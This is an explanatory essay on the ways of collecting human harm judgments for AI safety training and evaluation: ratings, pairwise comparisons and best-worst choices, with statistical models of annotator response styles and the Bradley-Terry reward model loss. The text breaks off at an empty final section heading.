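# Ratings, pairwise comparisons and best-worst choices as ways to collect human feedback on AI safety

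## What safety feedback asks people to judge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce answers that insult a group, put a reader in danger or help someone commit a crime. Developers therefore pay people, or ask volunteers, to read such answers and judge how harmful they are. These people are called annotators, and what they judge, usually a prompt or a model's answer, is called an item. Developers can ask for these judgments in several ways, called elicitation formats. In a rating, the annotator places one item on a fixed scale. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator picks the more harmful of two items, and in a best-worst choice, the most and the least harmful of three or more.

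All three formats are meant to capture severity, which is how harmful an annotator takes an item to be. That judgement depends a good deal on the instructions. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a safety dataset from Peking University, defines three levels by how far the harm reaches and how much effort recovery takes. People can deal with a minor harm themselves, a moderate one calls for professional or government help, and a severe one affects whole groups and calls for national or international resources. Other definitions also include how likely the harm is to happen.

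If the instructions don't say how to weigh the different parts of a safety judgment, annotators choose their own weights. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, reports low agreement among domain experts who gave each answer a single harm score. It attributes this to experts giving different weights to how easily someone could carry out what the answer describes and how much new risk the answer adds. Detailed steps for a fairly harmless experiment score high on the first, while theorising about an extreme weapon without usable parameters scores high on the second. The benchmark scores the two parts separately, which makes the experts' task clearer, but somebody still has to decide how to combine the scores.

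### What developers do with the judgements

The best-known use of human feedback is training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method of the same name (RLHF), in which developers start with a model that can follow instructions and collect people's preferences between its answers. They then fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer, and adjust the first model until it writes answers that score well. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the answers people preferred while lowering that of the others.

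A ranking of answers is enough for both routes. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some early projects let annotators record how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the response to a win or loss before training. Ratings can also supply a ranking, since a developer can pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Converting a ranking into ratings requires extra information.

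A ranking shows only that the winning answer is better than the alternatives the annotator saw, and even that answer may be unacceptable. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of safety preference data, reports that 45 percent of the preferred answers in *BeaverTails*, an earlier dataset from the Peking University group, carried a harmful label. A ranking also doesn't measure how good or harmful each answer is. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this point about RLHF rewards and uses human harm scores instead, because it aims to keep a model's risk below a preset level.

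Some training schemes need amounts too. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward for an answer is

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, while a borderline one falls somewhere in between. Suppose a fully safe answer has h = 0.6, so that it earns 0.6, and a borderline answer has h = 0.9. If s for the borderline answer is 0.5, it earns 0.45 and loses. If s is 0.8, it earns 0.72 and wins. The safe answer ranks above the borderline one on safety in both cases, so the order alone cannot settle which behaviour the training will reward. OpenAI takes both scores from models, but the need for a graded safety score would be the same if people supplied it.

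A second use is the safety filter, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks some of them. A filter must decide whether each item is acceptable, and most public training data for filters consists of yes-or-no labels. But platforms differ in what they accept. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that X allows consensual adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities restrict it. The paper's test set sorts items into five severity tiers, from benign to extreme, and defines three regimes: strict accepts only benign items, moderate also accepts low-severity items, and loose accepts everything up to moderate severity. The researchers retuned each open filter's threshold for each regime, but the filters still performed poorly. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) fell by 19.2 percent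 between the strict regime and the loose one. Severity scores, unlike yes-or-no labels, let a developer change the cutoff without asking the annotators again.

The third use is evaluating finished models, where the kind of judgment needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A ranking is enough to show which of two models is safer. Measuring the share of unacceptable answers requires a yes-or-no judgment of each answer, and many evaluations end with that judgment. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), for example, counts a response as unsafe if it meets at least one harm criterion written for that prompt and no exemption applies. Measuring how bad the failures are requires judgments of severity. Yuan and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use and had three to five people judge each pair of answers, rating the safety of each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). With ratings of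 2 and 3 counted as safe, GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.90 and the older o3 scored 0.85, so the unsafe share fell by about a third. The share of answers rated 0 fell by half. The yes-or-no figure understates the improvement because it counts a borderline answer and a plainly dangerous one as the same failure.

Papers differ in how much of the severity scale they keep. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) has annotators label prompts and answers on four severity levels in each of four harm categories, and keeps a yes-or-no version only for compatibility with older work. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a multilingual test, collected human ratings from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful) and found that an AI judge agreed with people more closely when both sets of scores were reduced to safe or unsafe. This result supports using the AI judge for yes-or-no verdicts more than for measuring severity, because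 the reduced scores hide disagreements between ratings such as 4 and 5, which both count as unsafe.

### The question in three forms

A rating question might read: "How harmful is this answer, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe)?" *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a study from the data company Appen, put 726 hostile prompts to two successive releases of four model families and collected 82,256 ratings from annotators. On its scale, 1 means no harm or negative impact, 3 means noticeable but manageable harm, and 5 means severe and possibly irreversible harm. The study also reports an attack success rate, the share of prompts on which a model produced any harmful content. This was 0.60 for Pixtral Large on text-only prompts and about 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A flat refusal and a useful, harmless answer both get a 1 on the scale, so a model can get a good average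 by declining to answer. For this reason, annotators also flagged refusals separately.

The pairwise version is the shorter question "Which of these two answers is more harmful?" *PKU-SafeRLHF* is the main public example for model answers, with 166,800 comparisons. Annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe and give the unsafe ones a severity level. Then they say which of two answers to the same prompt is safer. They have to choose even if both answers are at the same level, unless the texts are nearly identical. GPT-4 supplies a suggested label and an analysis for annotators to refine, so the choices are not purely human. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) describes a similar task outside AI feedback, by the Google unit Jigsaw, in which raters marked the more harmful of two online comments according to their own notion of toxicity.

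A best-worst question could be: "Of these four answers, which is the most harmful and which is the least harmful?" This format is rare in AI safety work, and the closest well-documented dataset concerns comments written by people. In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) showed annotators four Reddit comments at a time and asked for the most offensive and the least offensive. They turned these choices into scores between −1 and 1 for 6,000 comments. Their instructions also defined "least offensive" as "most supportive", so the bottom of their scale is praise rather than the mere absence of harm that would mark the bottom of a harm scale.

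In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had pairs of students rank the answers of three small models from 1 to 3, with 3 the most harmful, and give 0 to any answer that was not harmful. Picking the best and worst of three answers fixes the whole order, so a ranking without zeros carries the same information as a best-worst choice. The zero also shows whether raters found an answer harmful, but it changes the meaning of the other scores. A 1 marks the least harmful answer in the pattern 1, 2, 3 but the most harmful in 0, 0, 1. Atil and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore avoid ordinary correlation measures, but they also report average scores for each model, which are hard to interpret for the same reason.

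### "More harmful" and "better overall"

Asking about harm is different from asking about quality, whatever the format. Ji and colleagues explain why in their guidelines, using a request for bomb-making instructions as an example. A more accurate and complete answer to that request is better as an answer but also more dangerous. In one pair from their dataset, both answers explain how to break into a government database, and both are labelled "unsafe" and "severe", but the annotation marks the first as more helpful and the second as less harmful. An annotator who had to pick the better answer overall would have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and nobody could tell from the choice how they had done so.

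*BeaverTails* (2023) collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues later compared separate questions with a single overall one by training three models on each kind of data. On harmlessness, the models trained on separate answers beat their untrained versions more often than the models trained on overall answers did, by 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points. The training algorithm also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking separately.

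Ratings can blur the two questions as well. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a Japanese safety dataset, uses a five-level scale taken from Meta's work on Llama 2. Level 1 is for major safety violations and level 2 is for lesser ones, while answers at levels 3 to 5 have no violations and differ only in usefulness and other aspects of quality. An average over the scale therefore mixes harm with quality, but the share of answers at levels 1 and 2 can still be used to measure how often answers violate safety.

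OpenAI's evaluation asked reviewers to rate the safety of answers, choose the more helpful answer, and then choose the one with the better balance of helpfulness and safety. In a controlled comparison of two training methods, the newer method scored slightly higher on safety, at 0.90 against 0.87. Reviewers found the newer method's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the older method's 30 percent of the time. They also clearly preferred the newer method's balance of helpfulness and safety. Someone who saw only the balance result might have concluded that the newer method was much safer.

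### Four answers and three annotators

In an invented example, three annotators, P, Q and R, rate four answers, A, B, C and D, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). A developer then counts every rating of 3 or more as "harmful".

| Annotator | A | B | C | D | Answers flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | B, C, D |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | C, D |
| R | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | A, B, D |

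P and Q put the four answers in the same order, but P's ratings are all one point higher. This is level disagreement, where annotators agree on how items rank by harm but differ on how harmful they all are. If the developer asked P and Q to compare any two of the answers, they would choose the same one. They would still disagree about B, which P would block and Q would let through. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether P takes harm more seriously or just tends to use higher numbers.

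R's ratings show order disagreement, where annotators differ on which items are more harmful than others. R's average rating is 3.5, the same as P's, so R is no stricter or more lenient than P overall. But R reverses the order of A, B and C, and so contradicts P and Q on three of the six possible pairs. The two ingredients of harm in *SciHazard* suggest a possible reason. If A gives exact steps for something with modest consequences, and C discusses a catastrophe without usable detail, an annotator who worries about what people can carry out will rate A as more harmful, while one who worries about the scale of the damage will rate C as more harmful. Real ratings also differ between people. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 100 ratings for each of 150 prompts and linked systematic disagreement to the annotators' own traits.

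All three annotators flag D, and only R flags A. Whether B is flagged depends on how the developer combines the ratings. A majority vote flags B, because P and R both rate it 3. If the developer averages the ratings first, the four answers get 2.33, 2.67, 3.00 and 4.67, and B passes as acceptable because its average is below the same cutoff of 3.

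## Ratings and response style

Following earlier work on survey psychology, Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, split the process of giving a rating into four steps. People interpret the question, recall relevant information, form a judgement, and map that judgement onto one of the available categories. Two annotators can form the same judgement and still pick different categories. In the invented example, P and Q's ratings were one point apart on all four answers, but they may have felt the same about each one.

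### From felt severity to a category

A model with ordered categories describes the last two steps. Let x be the severity an annotator feels in an item, on a continuous scale with no fixed unit. Judgement is a little unsteady, so on any one occasion the annotator works from

y = x + e,

where e is random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each annotator also has cutpoints, the levels of felt severity at which they move from one category to the next. A five-point scale has four of them, c₁ to c₄, in rising order. The annotator gives a 1 if y is below c₁, a 2 if it lies between c₁ and c₂, and so on up to a 5 above c₄. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of rating k is

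P(k) = Φ((cₖ − x)/σ) − Φ((cₖ₋₁ − x)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and c₀ and c₅ stand for minus and plus infinity. Both x and the cutpoints can differ from one annotator to the next.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) use a model of this kind in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* and illustrate it with age. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are a child, a young adult, middle-aged or elderly. People might call anyone over 40 elderly where life expectancy is low, but not elsewhere. Two 45-year-olds could then give different answers even though both know their age.

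The same thing could have happened with P and Q if both felt severities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 in answers A, B, C and D, but P's cutpoints were 5, 15, 25 and 35 and Q's were 15, 25, 35 and 45. Without error, these cutpoints produce the ratings in the earlier table. With an error of σ = 5, P would rate B as 3 or more, and so flag it as harmful, about 84 percent of the time, while Q would do so about 16 percent of the time.

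The same ratings would also result if P and Q shared Q's cutpoints but P felt every answer to be 10 units more harmful. The formula contains only the differences between cutpoints and felt severity, so adding 10 to x has the same effect as subtracting 10 from every cutpoint. In statistical terms, the ratings don't identify which explanation is right, and more ratings of the same kind would not help. But R gave A a 4 and C a 2, and no set of rising cutpoints could produce those ratings, except through error, if R's felt severities were in the same order as P's and Q's.

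The same ambiguity appears in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that people labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the dataset's 15,383 training posts. In 405 of 950 disputed test posts, they used only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper calls this consistent with genuine disagreement about thresholds, but it is equally consistent with annotators who feel much the same about the posts and use the two labels differently.

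### What an average takes for granted

The usual way to turn ratings into a severity score is to average them. Under the cutpoint model, an annotator's expected rating of an item is

1 + Φ((x − c₁)/σ) + Φ((x − c₂)/σ) + Φ((x − c₃)/σ) + Φ((x − c₄)/σ),

because every cutpoint that the judgement passes adds one point. For B, this comes to 3.0 for P and 2.0 for Q. The cutpoints count for as much as the felt severity does, and an average across annotators mixes the two.

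The effect depends on who rates which items. If every annotator rates every item, P's extra point raises all the averages equally, so the ranking stays the same but the number of items above a fixed cutoff changes. In large datasets, different people usually rate different items, which distorts the ranking too. If P alone rates B and Q alone rates C, both answers score 3, although P and Q agree that C is more harmful.

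Averaging also gives more weight to people who use more of the scale. Suppose one annotator rates answer E as 5 and answer F as 1, while two others rate E as 2 and F as 3. The averages are 3.0 for E and 2.33 for F, so E is ranked as more harmful even though two of the three annotators rated F as more harmful. That may be right if the first annotator feels a much larger difference than the others, but if that person simply prefers the ends of the scale, the average gives their opinion too much weight.

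Finally, averaging ratings means treating the categories as equally spaced, although their labels only give an order. On the scale in Appen's study, a 3 is manageable and a 5 may be irreversible. Two answers rated 3 have the same average as one rated 1 and one rated 5, but few people would call the two pairs equally bad.

### Scale points and labels

Part of the variation in cutpoints comes from the design of the rating scale. Weijters and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 1,207 people, using eight versions of a scale that had four to seven points and labels on either every point or only the two ends. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report in their review, *Response Styles in Survey Research*, that people in this experiment chose the extremes less often when the scale had more points and when every point had a label. Full labels and a neutral midpoint also moved answers towards agreement.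 Other researchers, who labelled only the ends, found that the number of points had no effect on extreme answers between five and eleven points, but that people began to favour the middle at nine or more. The reviewers think the difference in labelling may explain the conflicting results.

If only the ends of a scale have labels, each annotator has to work out what the points in between mean. Weijters and colleagues note that on a four-point scale from "fully disagree" to "fully agree", people can read the second point as "slightly disagree", "disagree" or even "agree". They recommend labelling every point when a researcher wants to report averages or percentages, as most harm evaluations do. For studying how variables relate to each other, they prefer labels only at the ends, because people then use the scale in a way that fits linear models better. However, King and colleagues write that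 concrete end labels undoubtedly help but are often insufficient, and "severe" leaves at least as much room for interpretation as "elderly".

More points on a rating scale are useful only if people can tell them apart. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 people judged 50,070 social media comments on ten questions that range from respect to calls for genocide. Nine of the questions offered five answers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that merging some of the answers gave a better-calibrated scale. The question about insults kept four categories, the one about humiliation three, and those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide only two. Finer gradations therefore worked worst on the questions about the most severe speech, where safety teams might most want them.

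The numbers on a scale can also affect ratings. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked AI judges to rate toxicity on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, the scores were on average 0.31 points higher than human ratings. They suspect that the judges treated zero as "neutral" and not as the middle of the range. They did not test whether people do the same.

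### The main response styles

Some differences between annotators have little to do with the form or the item. In *Different styles, different times*, Henninger and Plieninger (2020) describe response styles as traits of the person, tendencies to prefer certain categories whatever the question is about. In the classic account from survey research, *Response styles in marketing research*, Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001) studied large, representative samples of consumers in 11 European Union countries. They distinguish a tendency to agree or disagree with any statement, a preference for the ends of the scale, a preference for its midpoint, and answering without regard to the question. Research on examiners and other professional raters adds strictness and leniency, the habits of marking everything low or everything high.

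In the cutpoint model, most of these habits correspond to a particular arrangement of cutpoints.

| Style | What the annotator tends to do | Cutpoints on a five-point harm scale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Accepts most statements, so rates both "this is harmful" and "this is safe" highly | Low for both statements |
| Extreme | Picks 1 or 5 | Close together |
| Middle | Picks 3 | A wide gap between c₂ and c₃ |
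| Strict | Gives high harm ratings throughout | All low |
| Lenient | Gives low harm ratings throughout | All high |

Agreement matters more when a form presents a claim such as "This answer could hurt someone" than when the question is "How harmful is this answer?", which contains no statement to accept. The strict and lenient rows need more care because an annotator's high ratings may come from a considered view of harm, which is not a response style even though the ratings look the same.

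Response styles can create correlations between ratings as well as shift their averages. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that in Baumgartner and Steenkamp's work, people's stated concern for health had a correlation of 0.28 with ethnocentrism, which fell to 0.02 after a correction for response styles. The correlation between concern for health and concern for quality fell from 0.40 to 0.20. If annotators rate both how insulting and how dangerous an answer is, those who give high numbers to everything will likewise make the two kinds of harm look more closely related than they are.

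A similar distortion arises when researchers compare people's answers with a model's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measures how well language models match the values of different groups in European surveys. As a check, it scores an artificial model that always picks the midpoint of the scale and so has no values to match. People who answer further from the midpoint get lower expected scores against a model whose answers average out there. A developer who compared an AI judge's harm ratings with those of individual annotators could likewise mistake a habit of choosing 1s and 5s for a difference in values.

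Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite studies in which several response styles persisted over a year, and the tendency to agree persisted over four. A person's background predicts these styles poorly. In a Belgian sample, demographic variables explained between 1.4 and 8.3 percent of the variation, depending on the style, so adjusting for age or education would leave most of it in place. Differences between countries follow clearer patterns. De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, examined 12,506 consumers in 26 countries and related extreme answering to national culture as well as to personal traits. People who answer in a second language also choose the middle of the scale more and the extremes less, which should concern developers who give English forms to annotators around the world.

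### Why a choice cancels the habit

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison between an item and a hidden threshold. In a choice between two items, the second item takes the threshold's place. An annotator who has to say which of A and B is more harmful picks B if

x_B + e_B > x_A + e_A.

If the errors are independent, the probability of picking B is Φ((x_B − x_A)/(σ√2)), which does not depend on the cutpoints. For the invented numbers, this is about 92 percent for both P and Q, whether P has lower cutpoints or feels every answer to be 10 units worse. In the second case, the 10 units cancel when x_A is subtracted from x_B.

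Stretching the scale doesn't affect choices either. Someone who writes 1, 3 and 5 where Q would write 2, 3 and 4 has changed the numbers but not the order. If the person also feels larger differences between the options, those differences stand out more clearly against the error, so the choices become more consistent but still favor the same options.

One person's ratings also preserve that person's order, except between items with the same rating. In *DisaBench* (2026), for example, four annotators' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of harm categories were almost identical. An annotator who mostly uses 1 and 5 leaves many items tied, and no later correction can recover their order. Fageot and colleagues raise this problem for recommender systems, where the best items may all have the top score. A test full of hostile prompts could similarly leave many of the worst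 answers with the same score.

Raters have habits when making choices too, such as favouring whichever answer comes first or declaring many ties. Choices also remove some real differences of opinion along with differences in rating style. If P really thinks every answer is more harmful than Q does, P's choices won't show it.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people rate and compare the same items, which makes it possible to see how much individual habits affect each format. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works for artistic quality, not harm, with five experts assigned to each of three kinds of painting. Each expert first rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on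 the same aspects.

The experts used the rating scale in very different ways. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Their pairwise judgements varied less. Individual experts chose painting A in 52.8 to 70.0 percent of comparisons and judged 0 to 25.7 percent to be ties. Mean scores and win rates are different measures, so their ranges can't be compared exactly, but the range from 10 to 81 percent is far wider than either range in the pairwise judgements.

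This happened even though the researchers had tried to give everyone the same scale. Experts previewed reference paintings for the score levels on each aspect and could look at them again while rating. Some of the spread may come from the material, since the three groups judged different paintings, but each set contained good, medium and poor works, which makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The expert who averaged 2.30 may habitually give low marks or may have high standards, and we can't tell which from the figures.

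The experts also agreed more about the order of the paintings when they compared them than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Ties and unsteady judgement could explain the difference, but a uniform shift in someone's scores could not, because W depends only on the order. When the researchers turned each expert's ratings into implied choices on the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7 percent of the pairs, compared with 42.4 percent in the direct comparisons.

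The comparisons had some advantages over the ratings. Each expert made 3,060 comparisons and only 250 ratings, and comparisons took up about 108 of the project's 115 hours. Zhao and colleagues report that the difference in agreement remained when they equalised the number of judgements, but the experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. Judging art also differs from judging safety, because art experts never have to decide whether a painting is too dangerous to show to anyone. People may have firmer views about danger than about brushwork and so use a harm scale more deliberately, or their moral differences may make their ratings vary even more.

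### Centring each person's scores

The simplest correction subtracts each annotator's own average from their ratings. P's ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 average 3.5, so they become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Q's ratings average 2.5 and become the same four numbers. R's ratings become 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and 1.5, so R's different order is still visible.

To correct for stretched scales as well, researchers divide the centred ratings by each person's standard deviation. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), which collected 36 ratings per participant, measures agreeing style by a participant's mean rating and extreme style by the share of 1s and 5s. It then repeats the main analysis on standardised ratings to see whether the findings depend on how people used the scale. Standardising removes differences between participants in level and spread "by design",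 so the paper draws only on the patterns that remain. This is a sensible check for studying which sounds go with which tastes, but in harm ratings the level is often part of what the developer wants to know. If P's higher ratings reflect a real concern, centring removes it and makes P's and Q's ratings look the same.

Centring can also damage the ranking if annotators see different items. Suppose P rates only C and D, as 4 and 5, while Q rates only A and B, as 1 and 2. After centring, A and C both score −0.5, and B and D both score 0.5. B looks as harmful as D, which neither annotator believes. Centring is safe only if everyone rates the same items or gets a random selection large enough for differences between the selections to average out.

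### Modelling personal cutpoints

A statistical model can separate the items from the people without assuming that everyone saw an equally harmful selection. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus comes from a project of this kind. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, gave each annotator 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set, so that chains of common comments connected people who otherwise read different things. Their model is

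log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that an annotator gives answer k to a question about a comment. The comment's hatefulness is θ. The other terms are obstacles to a higher answer: δ belongs to the question, since calling a comment genocidal takes more than calling it disrespectful, τₖ belongs to the step from one answer to the next, and α belongs to the annotator. Someone whose α is higher by 1 has odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring answers that are about 63 percent lower. Both Kennedy and colleagues and Sachdeva and Boudol call α the rater's "severity", but a high value means a high bar for calling something hateful. In the language of harm ratings, that person is lenient.

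The single term α moves all of an annotator's thresholds by the same amount, so it can describe P and Q but not someone who prefers the ends or the middle of the scale. King and colleagues' model also lets the gaps between thresholds vary with people's characteristics, and de Jong and colleagues model extreme answering directly. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies item response theory, the family of methods that includes Kennedy and colleagues' model, to human judgements of AI systems.

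The shared comments can show that one annotator is stricter than another, but not why, because the difference has the same two possible explanations as P's ratings. Kennedy and colleagues interpret α generously, as the annotator's "perspective". They expect people with very different values of α to rate the same comment differently, and care more about whether each person is consistent. They also supply α to the classifier they train, so it can use the differences between annotators. A developer who keeps only the severity score θ and discards α is treating all differences in strictness as response style, perhaps without noticing.

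### Reference vignettes

King and colleagues tried to get around the problem by also asking people to rate short descriptions of invented people, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale. One of their surveys asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. In the raw answers, the 430 Chinese respondents reported more say than the 551 Mexicans, whose country had recently voted its ruling party out of office. The vignettes described five people who lacked clean water and had different amounts of political influence. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with their vignette ratings, the order of the countries reversed. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of a man who cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

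The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale for the vignettes as they use it for the main question. Vignette equivalence means that, apart from random error, everyone perceives the same level in a given vignette. In a simplified version with two vignettes and no error, the corrected answer is

(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁),

where y is a person's main answer and z₁ and z₂ are that person's ratings of the low and the high vignette.

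For harm, the vignettes would be reference answers that every annotator rates. Suppose a developer uses A as the low reference and D as the high one. P's rating of B becomes (3 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1/3, and Q's becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1/3, so the correction again makes P's and Q's ratings identical. This is right if they differ only in how they use numbers. But if P truly finds A and D more harmful than Q does, vignette equivalence is false and the correction hides a real disagreement.

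The method fails more visibly with R, who rated A as 4 and D as 5, leaving the two references only one point apart. R's rating of B becomes (3 − 4)/(5 − 4) = −1, and C becomes −2. The corrected scores put R's opinion of C far below anything P or Q expressed, mostly because R disagrees about the reference answer A. King and colleagues' simpler method, which only records where an answer falls among the vignettes, treats inconsistent rankings of the vignettes as ties. This avoids absurd scores but loses information about the raters who rank the vignettes differently. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, a later paper on the technique, develops ways to evaluate and choose vignettes, which could help a developer avoid the most contested references.

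Choosing better examples would not solve this problem, because an annotator's view of a reference answer is itself an opinion about harm, which is what the developer set out to measure. King and colleagues' vignettes instead describe circumstances, such as whether someone can vote, which arguably amount to the same level of influence whoever is reading. Vignettes suit a developer who wants annotators to apply a written policy rather than their own views, because the policy then fixes the severity of each reference answer and anyone who rates it differently has made a mistake.

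### Telling habit from conviction

Separating an annotator's response style from their views on harm takes evidence from outside the harm ratings. One option is to add questions that only measure response style. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas advise at least five questions per style, and 10 to 14 when style is the main interest. An annotator who also picks 1s and 5s on those questions probably has a habit of choosing extremes. The evidence for this approach is mixed, because different measures of the same style don't match well. One study compared dedicated questions with counts from a survey's ordinary questions. The correlation between the two measures was moderate to strong for extreme responding, but low or very low for the tendency to agree.

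Another option is to ask people why they gave the ratings they did. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use the same calibrated rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. The raters differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Three raters are very few, and people can invent reasons for a habit after the fact, but the interviews suggest that the gaps reflect more than a preference for high or low numbers. Centring the psychiatrists' scores would have removed any steady gap between them before anyone could ask the reasons for it.

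## Pairwise comparisons

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used pairwise comparisons to measure how serious people think different crimes are. He paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, which made 171 pairs. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each pair, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". He also gave them short definitions, because some students in earlier trials hadn't known all the terms.

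Thurstone then treated the size of a majority as a distance. If 90 percent of people say that crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55 percent say that B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C. To turn percentages into distances, he assumed that impressions of each crime are normally distributed around an average. An even split then means no distance, and an 84 percent majority means a distance of one standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. He calculated each crime's final position from its comparisons with all the others.

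Positions on the scale predicted the votes fairly well. Thurstone expected 83 percent of the students to call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 percent did, although a few other predictions missed by 8 or 9 points. In the direct vote, 56 percent called homicide more serious than rape, but rape came out higher on the scale because of how students judged each against the other offences. Thurstone thought this mismatch might be due to chance. A score combines many comparisons, so it can contradict the direct vote on any one of them.

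### From felt severity to a probability

Thurstone's reasoning is an early random utility model, in which people choose by a hidden value plus random error, so the values can be estimated from how often people make each choice. For harm, the hidden value is felt severity, x, and an annotator comparing answers i and j picks the one with the higher sum of x and error. Thurstone's normal errors give the earlier formula with Φ, which has no simple closed form. Most later work uses errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of an error below t is exp(−exp(−t)), and these lead to the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects this derivation of the model and more than a dozen others.

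Let a = exp(x_i) and b = exp(x_j), and suppose the annotator perceives severity u in answer i. The chance of perceiving less than u in answer j is exp(−b·exp(−u)). The probability density of u itself is a·exp(−u)·exp(−a·exp(−u)). Multiplying the two and integrating over every possible u gives

P(i worse than j) = ∫ a·exp(−u)·exp(−(a + b)·exp(−u)) du = a / (a + b).

Dividing the top and bottom by a turns this into

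P(i worse than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_i − x_j))),

which is the logistic function of the severity gap. This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess in 1928.

The two error distributions reflect different assumptions about how people react to an answer. If a reaction is the average of many small impressions, the errors are roughly normal. If it depends only on the strongest impression, as when an annotator judges a long text by one alarming sentence, the Gumbel distribution fits better. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar, so the choice rarely matters much.

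A severity gap of 1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73 percent. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it can also be estimated from votes. If annotators vote 2 to 1 that i is worse, the implied gap is log 2, or about 0.69. With many items, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

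### Training a reward model

Reward models learn from the same formula. Thurstone worked out one number for each offence, whereas a reward model produces a number, r, for any answer, including those that no annotator has seen. High rewards are good, so the sign flips. If an annotator judged answer s safer than answer h, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_s − r_h)))).

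If the network scores the safer answer 1 point below the other, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 27 percent, and the loss is 1.31. If it scores the safer answer 1 point above, the loss is 0.31. The correction to the gap is proportional to the probability the network gave to the answer the annotator rejected, so it is almost three times as large in the first case.

Pairwise comparisons can also be derived from rankings. Lambert describes how annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but those pairs overlap heavily, and a reward model overfits if it is trained on them as unrelated examples. OpenAI therefore averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

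### The four answers, compared

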